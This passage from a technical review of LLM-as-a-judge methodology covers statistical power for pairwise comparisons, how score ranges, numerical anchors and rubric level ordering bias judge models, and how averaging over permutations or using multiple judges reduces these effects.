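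They start with a model of position flips, where the verdict changes when the answers swap places. Let *d* be how much better answer A is than answer B, γ the judge's bias towards the answer shown second, and ε₁ and ε₂ random noise. The judge prefers A if *d* − γ + ε₁ is above zero when A is shown first, and if *d* + γ + ε₂ is above zero when A is shown second. The bias and noise decide the outcome when *d* is close to zero, but they rarely matter when *d* is large, so both orders then usually give the same verdict. With a γ of 0.5 and normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, the two verdicts conflict in about 57 percent of cases if the answers are equally good, and in about 7 percent if *d* is 2.

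Zhang and Fan observed this pattern with DeepSeek-Flash as the judge, in comparisons between versions of a 7-billion-parameter model they trained to teach computer science in Chinese. The flip rate was about 12 percent when one version was clearly better and between 14.6 and 21.5 percent when the two were close. These results give the model only modest support because they come from seven comparisons, two of which used just 40 prompts.

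Flips and ties do not favour either system, so the test leaves them out. If a share η of prompts is indecisive, *N* prompts give (1 − η)*N* usable verdicts. The question is then how many are needed to distinguish a win share of 0.5 + Δ from an even split. With the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, the approximate number is

$$N \approx \frac{1}{1-\eta}\left(\frac{0.5 \times 1.96 + 0.84\sqrt{0.25 - \Delta^2}}{\Delta}\right)^2.$$

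If one system wins 53 percent of the decisive verdicts, an advantage of 3 percentage points, the numerator is about 1.40. Dividing it by 0.03 and squaring the result gives roughly 2,180 decisive verdicts. If 20 percent of prompts are indecisive, that takes about 2,720 prompts, and Zhang and Fan's exact calculation gives 2,737. The judge sees each pair twice, so 2,737 prompts require 5,474 calls. The number of prompts grows with the inverse square of the advantage, so a 10-point advantage needs 249 prompts, a 5-point advantage 983 and a 2-point advantage 6,159.

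Many evaluations are much smaller. With the 144 prompts that Zhang and Fan used in most of their comparisons, the smallest detectable advantage was about 13 points, and an advantage of 5 points would have gone unnoticed more than four times out of five. In one of these comparisons, a new version and the one in use won 61 verdicts each, so the developers kept the old version. On 1,359 multiple-choice questions, however, the new version was 2.9 points more accurate, a difference that chance would rarely produce. Zhang and Fan conclude that the judge led the developers to reject a better model. That may go too far, because multiple-choice questions test knowledge, while the judge compared written explanations, which may have been equally good. But 144 prompts were too few for the tie to establish that.

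The calculation also assumes the judge's verdicts are correct. Suppose the judge picks the better answer in 80 percent of decisive pairs. If one system is better in 53 percent of them, the verdicts will favour it in only 0.53 × 0.8 + 0.47 × 0.2 = 51.8 percent. The measured advantage shrinks from 3 points to 1.8, and the number of prompts needed rises from 2,737 to about 7,600. A judge that chose at random would show no advantage, however many prompts one used.

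The same reasoning applies to pointwise scores. The judge rates both systems' answers to each prompt, and *s* is the standard deviation of the per-prompt differences in score. Detecting an average difference of δ takes about (2.8 × *s*/δ)² prompts, which is 784 when *s* is 1 point and δ is 0.1 on a five-point scale. Using the same prompts for both systems removes the variation in how hard the prompts are. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared 40 pairs of models on right-or-wrong questions and found that a paired test was typically about twice as efficient as the formula for separate samples.

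For a fixed budget, adding prompts usually helps more than repeating runs. *Pinned and Still Unstable* found that between a fifth and three-quarters of neighbouring places on its leaderboards were statistically indistinguishable, mainly because the number of prompts was limited. Variation between the judge's runs contributed much less. Changing the judge had a larger effect than rerunning it. Of 15 expected orderings between models, 12 held in every rerun of the main judge, but only 8 held when the judge was changed. Adding prompts would not settle which judge was right.

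## Choosing the range of numbers

A developer who wants a pointwise rating has to tell the judge which numbers to use. Common ranges are 0 to 5, 1 to 7, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, and some prompts use a centered scale such as −3 to 3. In principle the choice should matter little, because a simple formula converts any range into any other. To place a score *s* from a range with minimum *a* and maximum *b* on a scale from 0 to 100, one computes

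$$100 \times \frac{s-a}{b-a}.$$

A 4 on a 0–5 scale and an 8 on a 0–10 scale both become 80 when rescaled to 0–100. When a judge rates the same response on both scales, its rescaled scores often differ by more than rounding can explain.

### The same answers on thirteen ranges

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini rate the same set of its own answers on thirteen ranges. The answers were to 2,284 tasks from six benchmarks. Kim and colleagues asked for a single number between two limits, based on correctness, completeness and quality, without describing what individual scores meant, and changed only the limits. They then rescaled every score to 0–100 and compared it with the score for the same answer on the 0–5 range.

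The table shows results for eight of the ranges on two benchmarks. Arena-Hard consists of difficult user requests, and IFEval tests whether an answer follows explicit instructions. "Moved" is the share of answers whose rescaled score differed from the 0–5 score by more than 10 points.

| Range | Arena-Hard mean | Arena-Hard moved (%) | IFEval mean | IFEval moved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 97.4 | – | 83.2 | – |
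| 0 to 1 | 94.9 | 4.8 | 80.2 | 28.1 |
| 0 to 10 | 93.3 | 6.2 | 81.4 | 20.0 |
| 0 to 100 | 93.3 | 6.6 | 82.5 | 24.2 |
| −5 to 5 | 97.6 | 5.0 | 82.0 | 21.4 |
| −5 to 2 | 98.0 | 7.2 | 82.7 | 25.7 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 88.3 | 23.4 | 77.2 | 32.2 |
| 0.74 to 1.48 | 89.9 | 28.8 | 77.6 | 36.4 |

Across all benchmarks and the twelve other ranges, 14.2 percent of scores moved by more than 10 points and 5.7 percent by more than 20. Rounding to whole numbers on the 0–5 scale shifts a score by at most 10 points, so rounding alone cannot explain the larger changes. Much of this movement does not show in the averages. On IFEval, the mean on 0–100 was within a point of the mean on 0–5, yet almost a quarter of the individual scores had moved.

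Open-ended tasks were more sensitive on average (19.9 percent of scores moved) than tasks with checkable answers (11.8 percent), although scores on Arena-Hard, which is open-ended, moved less than those on a set of competition mathematics problems. Switching to Korean instructions raised the share of Arena-Hard scores that moved from 28.8 to 53.8 percent on the 0.74–1.48 range but hardly changed it on 0–10.

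These disagreement rates probably include some of the judge's ordinary variation between runs. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reverses which end of the scale means "good" and accounts for this variation by comparing the resulting disagreement with the disagreement between repeated runs of one unchanged prompt. Without such a control, the 20 percent of IFEval scores that moved between 0–5 and 0–10 are hard to interpret, though the much larger changes on some odd intervals are easier to explain.

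### Numerical anchors

On the range from 6.2 to 7.2, GPT-5-mini gave 58.5 percent of the answers a 7.0. That score rescales to 80 on a 0–100 scale, because 7.0 is 0.8 above the minimum of a range that is 1.0 wide. On 0–5, the same judge gave 78.9 percent of the answers the maximum score, which rescales to 100. On 6.0–7.0, it gave 77.9 percent of them a 7.0, the maximum of that range, which also rescales to 100.

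The judge therefore favoured 7.0 whether or not it was the top of the range. Kim and colleagues call such favoured values anchors. On the range 6.2–7.2, 81.5 percent of scores differed by more than 10 points from the judge's scores on 0–100, compared with 16.0 percent on 6.0–7.0.

An unusual maximum does not always cause trouble. On 1.3–2.04, the judge wrote 2.04 in 53.1 percent of cases, and another common score, 2.00, still rescales to about 95. Only 12.1 percent of the scores on this range moved. On 3.7–4.7, the most common score was 4.6, and 59.2 percent of scores moved. The 59.2 percent figure is fragile because 4.6 rescales to 90, exactly 10 points below full marks, so a tiny rounding error can decide whether it counts as moved. Kim and colleagues leave open why 4.6 should be an anchor and why the judge often used 2.04 but seldom 7.2.

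Narrow ranges make the problem worse because rescaling them magnifies every deviation. On a 0–100 scale, a difference of 0.1 becomes 2 points if the original range was 0–5, 13.5 points if it was 0.74–1.48, and 25 points if it was 0.3–0.7. When Kim and colleagues kept the minimum at 0.74 and raised the maximum from 1.48 to 15.74, the share of scores that moved fell from 16.0 to 9.6 percent.

Judges favour certain numbers on ordinary scales too. The three judges that Gondara and colleagues tested on a 0–100 scale gave multiples of five for between 74.7 and 99.6 percent of their scores, which explains why they used so few of the 101 values. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) found a similar pattern in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On a scale from 1 to 100, most of their scores for summaries fell between 70 and 100, with peaks at round numbers. People also favour round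 numbers when they rate.

In the most extreme case, reported in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 graded Thai bar-exam essays on a scale with half points. It gave each of the 15 essays in one comparison either 3.5 or 7.5. Its written justifications were coherent legal analyses, so the problem seems to be how it turned its assessments into numbers. Its average over 150 grades was 5.03, which was not close to any score it usually gave.

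Shifting the range can also change how a judge ranks answers. In *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Fujinuma (2025) asked small open models to rate the coherence of news summaries on four five-point scales. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.384 on 0–4, 0.309 on 1–5, 0.257 on 2–6 and 0.426 on 3–7. Qwen2.5 14B's correlation fell from 0.468 on 1–5 to 0.313 on 2–6. On 2–6, the Llama models mostly wrote 4, while the smaller Qwen models mostly wrote 2.

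Models of the same family had similar anchors, and Fujinuma used this to correct for them with contrastive decoding. This method takes the main model's log-probability for each digit, subtracts a weighted log-probability from a smaller model of the same family, and picks the digit with the highest result. A digit that both models favour regardless of the summary loses its advantage. For Qwen2.5 14B, this raised the average correlation over the four ranges from 0.392 to 0.438. It made almost no difference on 1–5, so a developer free to use that range would have gained little from it.

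### Telling the judge when to use the maximum

Kim and colleagues tried two changes to the prompt. In one, they listed every permitted score, for example 6.2, 6.3 and so on up to 7.2. In the other, they told the judge to give the maximum to a fully correct answer, the minimum to a completely incorrect one, and intermediate values to partially correct ones. The table gives the share of scores on the 6.2–7.2 range that differed by more than 10 points from those on the 0–5 range.

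| Benchmark | Original prompt (%) | List of scores (%) | Maximum explained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 64.8 | 25.4 | 3.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 93.7 | 81.1 | 28.6 |
| IFEval | 92.9 | 83.4 | 54.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 97.1 | 93.7 | 71.6 |

Listing the scores helped much less, so overlooking 7.2 as an option was not the judge's main difficulty. Explaining the maximum worked best where "fully correct" has a clear meaning. On Arena-Hard, the judge still gave the maximum to only 24.2 percent of answers.

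The comparison may overstate the improvement. The 0–5 prompt did not explain the maximum, and the judge gave full marks to most answers anyway. Any instruction that raised scores would therefore have brought them closer to the reference, even if it did not make them more accurate.

### Strong and weak judges

Kim and colleagues compared seventeen judges on science and mathematics questions with known answers. They used AUROC to measure how well each judge separated correct from incorrect answers. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then compared each judge's scores on a 0–5 scale with its scores on a 0.74–1.48 scale.

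| Judge | AUROC | Scores that moved by more than 10 points (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.934 | 12.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.913 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.907 | 5.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.888 | 94.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.875 | 88.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.841 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.696 | 99.1 |

Stronger judges were usually less sensitive to the range, but not always. Llama 3.1 70B separated correct from incorrect answers better than Qwen3 8B, yet nearly all its scores moved when the range changed. Larger models were not always less sensitive either. In the Qwen3 family, 15.7 percent of scores moved at 8 billion parameters and 21.0 percent at 32 billion.

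For Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, the average change was more than 50 points. An anchor could produce changes that large. If a judge wrote 1.0 for a perfect answer on a range of 0.74–1.48, the score would be rescaled to 35 instead of 100. This is a guess, because the raw scores in the anchor analysis come from GPT-5-mini, not from these two models.

Changing the range can change the scores without changing the ranking. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, Kim and colleagues compared eight models that had answered the mathematics problems and the Arena-Hard prompts. The average Arena-Hard score was 9.8 points lower on the 0.74–1.48 range than on 0–5, but the order of the eight models was the same on all six ranges tested. Most of the models were far apart, with Arena-Hard scores from 42.3 to 96.4 on the 0–5 range, so the result is weak evidence about models of nearly equal quality.

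### Finer scales and human ratings

None of these results shows which range gives the most accurate scores, because Kim and colleagues used the judge's own 0–5 scores as the reference. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared judges with people instead. The judges rated about 500 sentences for sentiment, from very negative to very positive, and about 500 others for toxicity. Ten people had rated each sentiment sentence from 1 to 7, fifteen had rated each toxicity sentence, and the average of their ratings was the reference.

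The experiment tested ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, with every combination of four scales and three levels of prompt detail, for a total of 120 designs for each of the two rating tasks. The table shows the average distance between a judge's score and the human average after conversion to the 1–7 scale.

| Scale | Sentiment | Toxicity | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
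| 1 to 7 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| −3 to 3 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| 0 to 1, two decimals | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.43 |

Vaugrante and Hagendorff report an average error of 0.44 points for the two finer scales and 0.55 for the two coarser ones. The centered scale accounts for part of that gap, since the 1–7 scale alone had an error of 0.51.

On toxicity, the centered scale made judges rate sentences 0.31 points too high on average. Rounding cannot explain this, because −3 to 3 has the same seven steps as 1 to 7. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that judges treat 0 as "neutral". A harmless sentence should get −3, but a judge that treats 0 as meaning no toxicity will give it 0, which converts to 4 on the 1–7 scale. This three-point error in one of every ten sentences would raise the average by 0.3.

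For sentiment, which does have a neutral midpoint, the centered scale did about as well as 1–7. Longer prompts that explained the scores reduced the problem with toxicity ratings.

### How much of the gain is rounding

The human reference is an average, so it is often a fraction such as 4.4, which a judge that writes whole numbers from 1 to 7 cannot match. If the human averages are spread evenly between whole numbers, even a judge that always chose the nearest one would be off by 0.25 points on average. On the 0–100 scale, one step equals 0.06 points on the 1–7 scale, so the same judge would be off by an average of 0.015 points. If it used only multiples of five, the average error would be 0.075 points.

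Real judges also make other errors, which rounding sometimes cancels, so rounding adds less than 0.25 to their average error. One can estimate the increase from the errors on the 0–100 scale by assuming that they follow a normal distribution. For sentiment, the average error was 0.33. Rounding those scores to whole points on the 1–7 scale would raise it to about 0.40, and the actual error on that scale was 0.41. For toxicity, rounding would raise the error from 0.54 to about 0.59, and the actual error was 0.61.

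By this estimate, rounding accounts for nearly all of the finer scale's advantage over 1–7 on sentiment and roughly two-thirds of it on toxicity. The assumptions are rough. Many harmless sentences probably have human averages close to 1, where rounding adds less error, and this would reduce rounding's share of the advantage. Rounding the 0–100 scores to the seven points and recomputing the error would test the estimate directly.

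The average bias, the gap between a judge's mean score and the human mean, supports the same conclusion. Rounding errors in both directions largely cancel in a mean, so a gain from rounding should barely affect the bias. The bias was 0.10 points on the 1–7 scale, 0.09 on 0–100 and 0.07 on 0–1.

A gain from rounding is still useful to anyone who needs scores close to human averages, but it does not show that a finer scale makes the judge assess the text better. Averaging several ratings or using the expected score can also produce fractional scores from a short scale.

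### Prompt detail and the choice of model

For toxicity, a better prompt helped more than a finer scale. The shortest prompt gave only the task and a few labelled points on the scale. The longest explained every labelled score, set out reasoning steps and added more examples. The average error fell from 0.68 points with the shortest prompt to 0.50 with the longest. For sentiment, it fell only from 0.39 to 0.36. The examples came from sentences on which the human raters had largely agreed, so the longer prompts also showed judges how those people used the scale.

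The direction of the bias depended mainly on the model, with some models tending to rate too high on both tasks and others too low. No model was consistently best, and the ranking changed with the scale. Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the top three for sentiment on the seven-point scales but between eighth and tenth on 0–100. The models' average errors on sentiment were all between 0.34 and 0.41, so small differences could easily change their order.

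Because different models err in different directions, averaging their scores reduces bias. Groups of three judges built on different models had 35 to 37 percent less bias than single judges when the prompt and scale could also vary. Averaging one model's scores over three scales helped much less, reducing bias on toxicity by only 4.6 percent once the centered scale was left out.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff also had the same models mark 600 answers to difficult questions as correct or incorrect, with the right answer in the prompt. Accuracy was about 96 percent at every level of prompt detail, but wrong answers marked as correct made up 81.3 percent of the errors with the shortest prompt and 52.4 percent with the longest. Low reasoning effort did not significantly change either figure. The reference labels came partly from the judges' own majority verdicts, so the accuracy is probably somewhat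 overstated.

### The evidence for 0 to 5

Li, Zhao and colleagues made a different recommendation in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (January 2026). They compared 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100 scales with six judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral 7B. Twelve graduate students rated the same 150 items on all three scales, in sessions at least about a week apart. The items came from six benchmarks on similarity of meaning, toxicity, moral choices, truthfulness, summaries and open-ended answers.

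Li and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which requires the scores to match as well as their order. If people give five answers 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the judge gives them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the ordinary correlation is 1, but the ICC is 0.83 because the judge is always one point too high. The ICC between the twelve people's average scores and the six judges' average scores was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10.

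Rounding does not explain this order, because the raters could use fractions on every scale. However, the advantage of 0–5 over 0–100 is small, at 0.013 in ICC. With 150 items, an ICC of about 0.85 has a larger standard error, roughly 0.02, although using the same items on both scales makes the comparison more precise. Changing the sampling temperature also had a larger effect, with Gemini's ICC on 0–100 ranging from 0.704 to 0.784 over four temperatures.

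The best scale also varied by task and model. The 0–5 scale had the highest agreement with people on four of the six benchmarks, while 0–100 was best for similarity of meaning and 0–10 for open-ended answers. GPT-4o, Qwen and DeepSeek did best on 0–5, Llama did equally well on 0–5 and 0–100, and Gemini and Mistral did best on 0–100.

The human raters may partly explain the poor result for 0–10. The model judges agreed with one another slightly more on 0–10 than on the other scales, but the human raters agreed with one another least on it. Most of the drop in human agreement was among the six men, whose ICC was 0.904 on 0–5 and 0.836 on 0–10. The six women had almost the same ICC on both. With so few raters, one or two people who used the 0–10 scale differently could have caused much of the effect.

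### Why the studies differ and which range to use

The two studies with human ratings contradict each other less than their recommendations suggest. Only the 0–100 range appears in both. Vaugrante and Hagendorff kept the human ratings fixed and changed only the judge's scale, while Li and colleagues had people rate again on each scale, so their result reflects changes to both the human and the judge's scales. Li and colleagues also allowed fractions, which removes the main disadvantage of a short scale. Both studies fit the interpretation that restricting a judge to a few whole numbers makes it less accurate, and that the range matters much less once fractions are allowed.

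The best range can also depend on how agreement is measured. Exact agreement favours short scales because, like the tie rate, it is bound to fall as the number of options grows, whereas distance from averaged human ratings favours fine scales. *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark on how models use stored memories about their users, chose a 5-point rubric after trying rubrics of 5 to 10 points with three judges on 30 samples. The judges agreed exactly on 40.0 percent of the samples with 5 points and on 13.3 percent with 10. Grouping neighbouring scores together brought the figures much closer, to 70.0 and 63.3 percent.

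When scores should match the average of several people's ratings, Vaugrante and Hagendorff's results support using 0–100 or a scale with decimals. They also support using centered scales only for qualities with a true neutral point, and spending any extra budget on a second or third model. Li and colleagues' results support using 0–5 with fractions when people will rate on the same scale. Those results give some reason to avoid 0–10, but only a weak reason to prefer 0–5 to 0–100.

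A finer scale helps in picking the best of several answers because it produces fewer ties. In tests by Gondara and colleagues, judges chose an answer that GPT-4 had rated highest more often on a 0–100 scale than on a 1–5 scale, by 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points. This benefit may not carry over to training. When the researchers trained small models on the answers selected with each scale, they found no reliable difference between the two.

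Kim and colleagues' results support using a familiar range with round limits, saying in the prompt what earns the maximum, and keeping the range fixed during a comparison. The same judge rating the same answers may produce a score of 93 on one range and 97 on another, as happened on Arena-Hard with 0–100 and 0–5. A developer who has to change the range midway should therefore rate some of the old answers again on the new range, and rerun the old prompt on the same answers to see how much scores vary when the range stays the same.

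## Writing the rubric and ordering its score levels

A rubric is the part of the prompt that describes what the judge should look for and, often, what each score means. Describing the levels helps on some tasks, as the longer prompts for toxicity showed, but it also turns the rating into something like a multiple-choice question. The judge picks whichever of the five options best fits the text, and its choice can depend on an option's place in the list as well as its meaning.

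The order and labels of the options can affect how language models answer multiple-choice questions. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the answer options of survey questions moved a small model's average answers about 0.20 towards the later options, on a scale from 0 to 1. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites evidence that an option's label, such as the letter A, can matter more than its position. If a rubric always runs from 1 to 5, a judge that favours the last option or its label looks the same as a generous judge.

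### Position bias among score levels

In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) changed the order of the rubric's score levels but kept each number attached to its description, to separate the effect of a level's position from the effect of its meaning. Six open-weight judges rated chat answers from MT-Bench and Vicuna-Bench (320 each), 96 stories from the HANNA dataset on six criteria, and news summaries from SummEval (1,600 ratings over four criteria).

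The judges scored each item ten times, with the five levels listed in a different order each time. Five of the orders were rotations of the ascending list (1-2-3-4-5, 2-3-4-5-1 and so on), and five were rotations of the descending one, so each score appeared in each position exactly twice. A judge that chose only by meaning would pick each position 20 percent of the time, whether it tended to give high or low scores. The table shows how often the judges picked the first and last positions.

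| Judge | Stories: first (%) | Stories: last (%) | Summaries: first (%) | Summaries: last (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.4 | 18.9 | 27.8 | 16.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.2 | 20.6 | 20.3 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.6 | 21.2 | 20.9 | 23.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 17.4 | 24.3 | 18.4 | 22.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 21.3 | 24.9 | 21.6 | 24.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 13.9 | 29.3 | 11.5 | 31.4 |

GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first position and Gemma 3 27B the last, while GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. Since all six models read the same prompts, the direction of the bias depends on the model. The larger Gemma was more biased than the smaller one, so a larger model is not necessarily less biased.

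Changes to the prompt did little to reduce the bias. Telling the judges to ignore the order left it at 99 percent of its original strength, and asking for step-by-step checks left it at 92 percent. Writing the levels as prose instead of a list raised it to 121 percent. Adding worked reference points for both ends of the scale helped most, reducing it to 66 percent. Neither a higher sampling temperature nor more reasoning effort removed it.

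Xu and colleagues also tried rubrics with two, three and nine levels, and recommend three or five because bias was usually lowest there. For Gemma 3 27B on HANNA and SummEval, their measure of bias works out at about 0.147 with five levels and was 0.220 with nine, an increase of about half. Their overall five-level figure is 0.114, which would make the increase roughly double, but it also includes two other datasets on which this judge was less biased on average.

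### Averaging over several orders

The usual remedy is to rate the same answer with the options in several orders and average the results. Suppose the judge chooses among "very poor", "poor", "fair", "good" and "excellent", which count as 1 to 5. Each option has a letter, and the letters stay in place while the descriptions move.

| Order of the descriptions, A to E | Judge's choice | Meaning | Score |
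|---|---|---|---|
| Ascending: very poor, poor, fair, good, excellent | E | excellent | 5 |
| Descending: excellent, good, fair, poor, very poor | B | good | 4 |
| Shuffled: fair, excellent, very poor, good, poor | D | good | 4 |

The average is (5 + 4 + 4)/3, or 4.33. Converting the letters to numbers by position would give 5, 2 and 4, which average 3.67, but this is wrong because the same position stands for different descriptions in different orders. Each choice must therefore be matched to its description before averaging. Using only the ascending and descending orders would leave "fair" in the middle both times, so a fully balanced design also needs rotations.

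To test whether this brings scores closer to human ratings, Xu and colleagues had each judge score every item ten times, using the ten balanced orders, ten random orders, or the ascending order every time. The table shows how much the balanced orders raised the correlation with human ratings compared with the repeated ascending order. An asterisk marks gains that chance is unlikely to explain. The second column gives the strength of each judge's position preference, estimated with a statistical model that separates it from the effects of the content and the judge's general leniency.

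| Judge | Position preference | Gain on stories | Gain on summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.40 | 0.075* | 0.083* |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.15 | 0.021 | 0.018* |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.23 | −0.009 | 0.050* |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.26 | 0.076* | 0.011 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.52 | −0.004 | 0.035* |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.72 | 0.070* | 0.027* |

The preference is on a logarithmic scale. If one place has a preference 0.72 higher than another, moving an option there roughly doubles its odds of being chosen, since *e*^0.72 is about 2.05. A difference of 0.15 raises the odds by only 16 percent.

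Permutation improved agreement with people on both datasets for GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 3 27B, but clearly on only one for the other four judges. Xu and colleagues conclude that it helps mainly when the judge is strongly biased. However, the gains only loosely track the strength of the bias. Gemma 3 12B had the second-strongest bias but gained nothing on stories, where the less biased Qwen3.5-27B gained the most.

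Some of the gain may also come from finer scores. The judges ran at temperature zero, so ten readings of one order were nearly identical and their average stayed close to a whole number, whereas ten different orders can produce an average such as 3.7. Sampling alone had a similar benefit for Qwen3.5-9B, whose correlation on stories rose from 0.22 to 0.31 at higher temperatures while its position bias stayed the same. Repeating the ascending order with sampling would have been a fairer comparison for all six judges.

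Three balanced orders of the score levels captured 70 percent of the gain from ten, and five captured 87 percent, while ten readings of a single order captured 8 percent. Random orders did about as well as balanced ones, so a developer can shuffle the levels three to five times and average the results.

Shuffling once per answer takes less computation but is less useful. It stops the bias from always favouring the same score, but adds noise to individual ratings. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), which presents a toolkit for rubric-based judging, compares runs with and without such shuffling on 80 chatbot conversations. Shuffling raised exact agreement with the reference labels by 0.4 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash and 4.3 for GPT-5.4-nano, but lowered it by 4.6 for Llama 3.1 8B. Each figure comes from a single run.

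The order can also change which answer ranks first. When Xu and colleagues ranked four answers per prompt, the balanced and ascending readings gave different top answers on 15 to 41 percent of prompts. The range was 21 to 38 percent even for GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no position preference on average. Ties among the whole-number scores probably explain some of these differences.

### The order of the criteria

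Some prompts ask for several ratings at once, such as coherence, relevance and fluency. In a separate test without level descriptions, Xu and colleagues moved each criterion through every place in the list. A criterion's place affected its score in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. The average gap between a criterion's highest-scoring and lowest-scoring places ranged from 0.21 to 0.53 points on a five-point scale, depending on the judge and dataset. Qwen3.5-9B rated stories' engagement 0.52 points above its usual average when that criterion came first and 0.25 below when it came fourth.

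A judge can be biased by the order of score levels without being biased by the position of criteria, or the reverse. GPT-OSS-120B showed almost no bias from the order of levels, but its average score gaps between criterion positions were 0.25 and 0.30 points. Averaging scores over different criterion orders clearly improved agreement with people in six of twelve judge-dataset combinations. The largest improvement was for GPT-OSS-20B on stories, where agreement rose from 0.201 to 0.290.

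Rao and Callison-Burch avoid the problem by sending each criterion to the judge in a separate call. With six criteria, this takes six calls per answer, compared with twelve for a fully balanced set of criterion orders.

### Numerals, letters and words

In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) changed both the order and the labels of the score levels. The original rubric listed the levels in ascending order, numbered 1 to 5. They tested five judges at temperature zero. The table shows rank correlations with human ratings on BiGGen Bench, a set of 2,780 responses with a rubric for each task.

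| Judge | Ascending 1–5 | Descending | Shuffled | Letters E–A | Roman numerals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.567 | 0.584 | 0.595 | 0.563 | 0.575 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.534 | 0.538 | 0.516 | 0.541 | 0.518 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.542 | 0.557 | 0.553 | 0.535 | 0.514 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.509 | 0.522 | 0.483 | 0.484 | 0.481 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.507 | 0.538 | 0.505 | 0.510 | 0.511 |

Listing the score levels in descending order changed between 24 and 46 percent of individual scores, and using letters changed between 18 and 31 percent. These figures include some ordinary variation between runs, which Li, Dou and colleagues did not measure.

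They recommend descending order or unconventional labels, and advise against shuffling. The evidence for this is modest. Descending order helped all five judges on BiGGen Bench but only three on FLASK, the other dataset with human ratings, and most differences were small. GPT-4o did best on BiGGen Bench with the shuffled rubric. Letter labels helped DeepSeek-V3 on all four datasets tested, but didn't consistently help any other judge. Developers have little reason to adopt a descending rubric or letter labels without first testing them on a sample with human ratings.

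*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* uses a harsher test than reordering the score levels. It reverses the scale, so that 1 means excellent. On news summaries, Gemma 4 31B repeated its score 97.7 percent of the time when the rubric stayed the same, but its scores under the normal and reversed rubrics matched only 80.8 percent of the time after conversion to the same direction. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 86.2 and 81.9 percent. In 34 of 35 combinations of judge and dataset, scores agreed less after reversal than after a simple rerun.

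The numbers therefore influence the judge independently of their descriptions. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) estimates this influence by asking the model for random numbers, then corrects the score probabilities for the numbers the model favours. Averaging scores from a normal and a reversed scale is simpler, but it was not consistently better than averaging two runs with the scale in the same direction.

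There is less evidence about using words as score levels. *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) studied how well judges rank whole systems. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) reproduces two of its prompts, one with numbers and one with five verbal levels from "Very Bad" to "Very Good". The numeric prompt first gives the range as 0 to 10 and later as 1 to 10. Even if the range were consistent, comparing the two prompts would not isolate the effect of words, because the numeric scale has about twice as many levels.

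Verbal labels also need numerical values before anyone can average them. *Beyond Yes and No* (2023), a paper on ranking search results, assigned 0, 1 and 2 to three verbal levels of relevance, and this worked well for ranking. Verbal labels make the choice of values explicit, but they don't settle how far apart those values should be.

### A reference answer with a score

Many rubrics include a sample answer and the score it deserves. Li, Dou and colleagues noticed that a financial-advice judge's scores for unrelated answers shifted after they added one 4-point example to its prompt. In their experiments, a sample answer worth 1 to 4 points pulled several judges' scores towards its own.

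Including a sample answer worth the full 5 points gave the best or nearly the best agreement with human ratings, even though it changed 35 to 49 percent of the scores. A large change in scores is therefore a poor reason, on its own, to reject a prompt. On BiGGen Bench, GPT-4o's correlation with human ratings was 0.567 for one run without a sample and 0.605 with a full-mark sample and a majority vote over three runs.

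### Graded levels or yes-or-no criteria

Instead of one graded rating, a developer can ask several yes-or-no questions, such as whether the answer cites a source or states the correct dose. This suits requirements with a clear threshold and cases where nobody can describe five distinct levels. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) states that five levels were too fine for some criteria, even for human experts, so the model developers used two.

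Specific questions can also make judges more consistent with one another. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, replaced ratings of abstract qualities with five to eight fixed criteria per question, each marked as met, partly met or not met. The rank correlation between judges rose from 0.35 to 0.82. The judges are all models, however, and could share the same mistakes. The new rubric also had both more specific criteria and fewer levels, so either change could have contributed to the gain.

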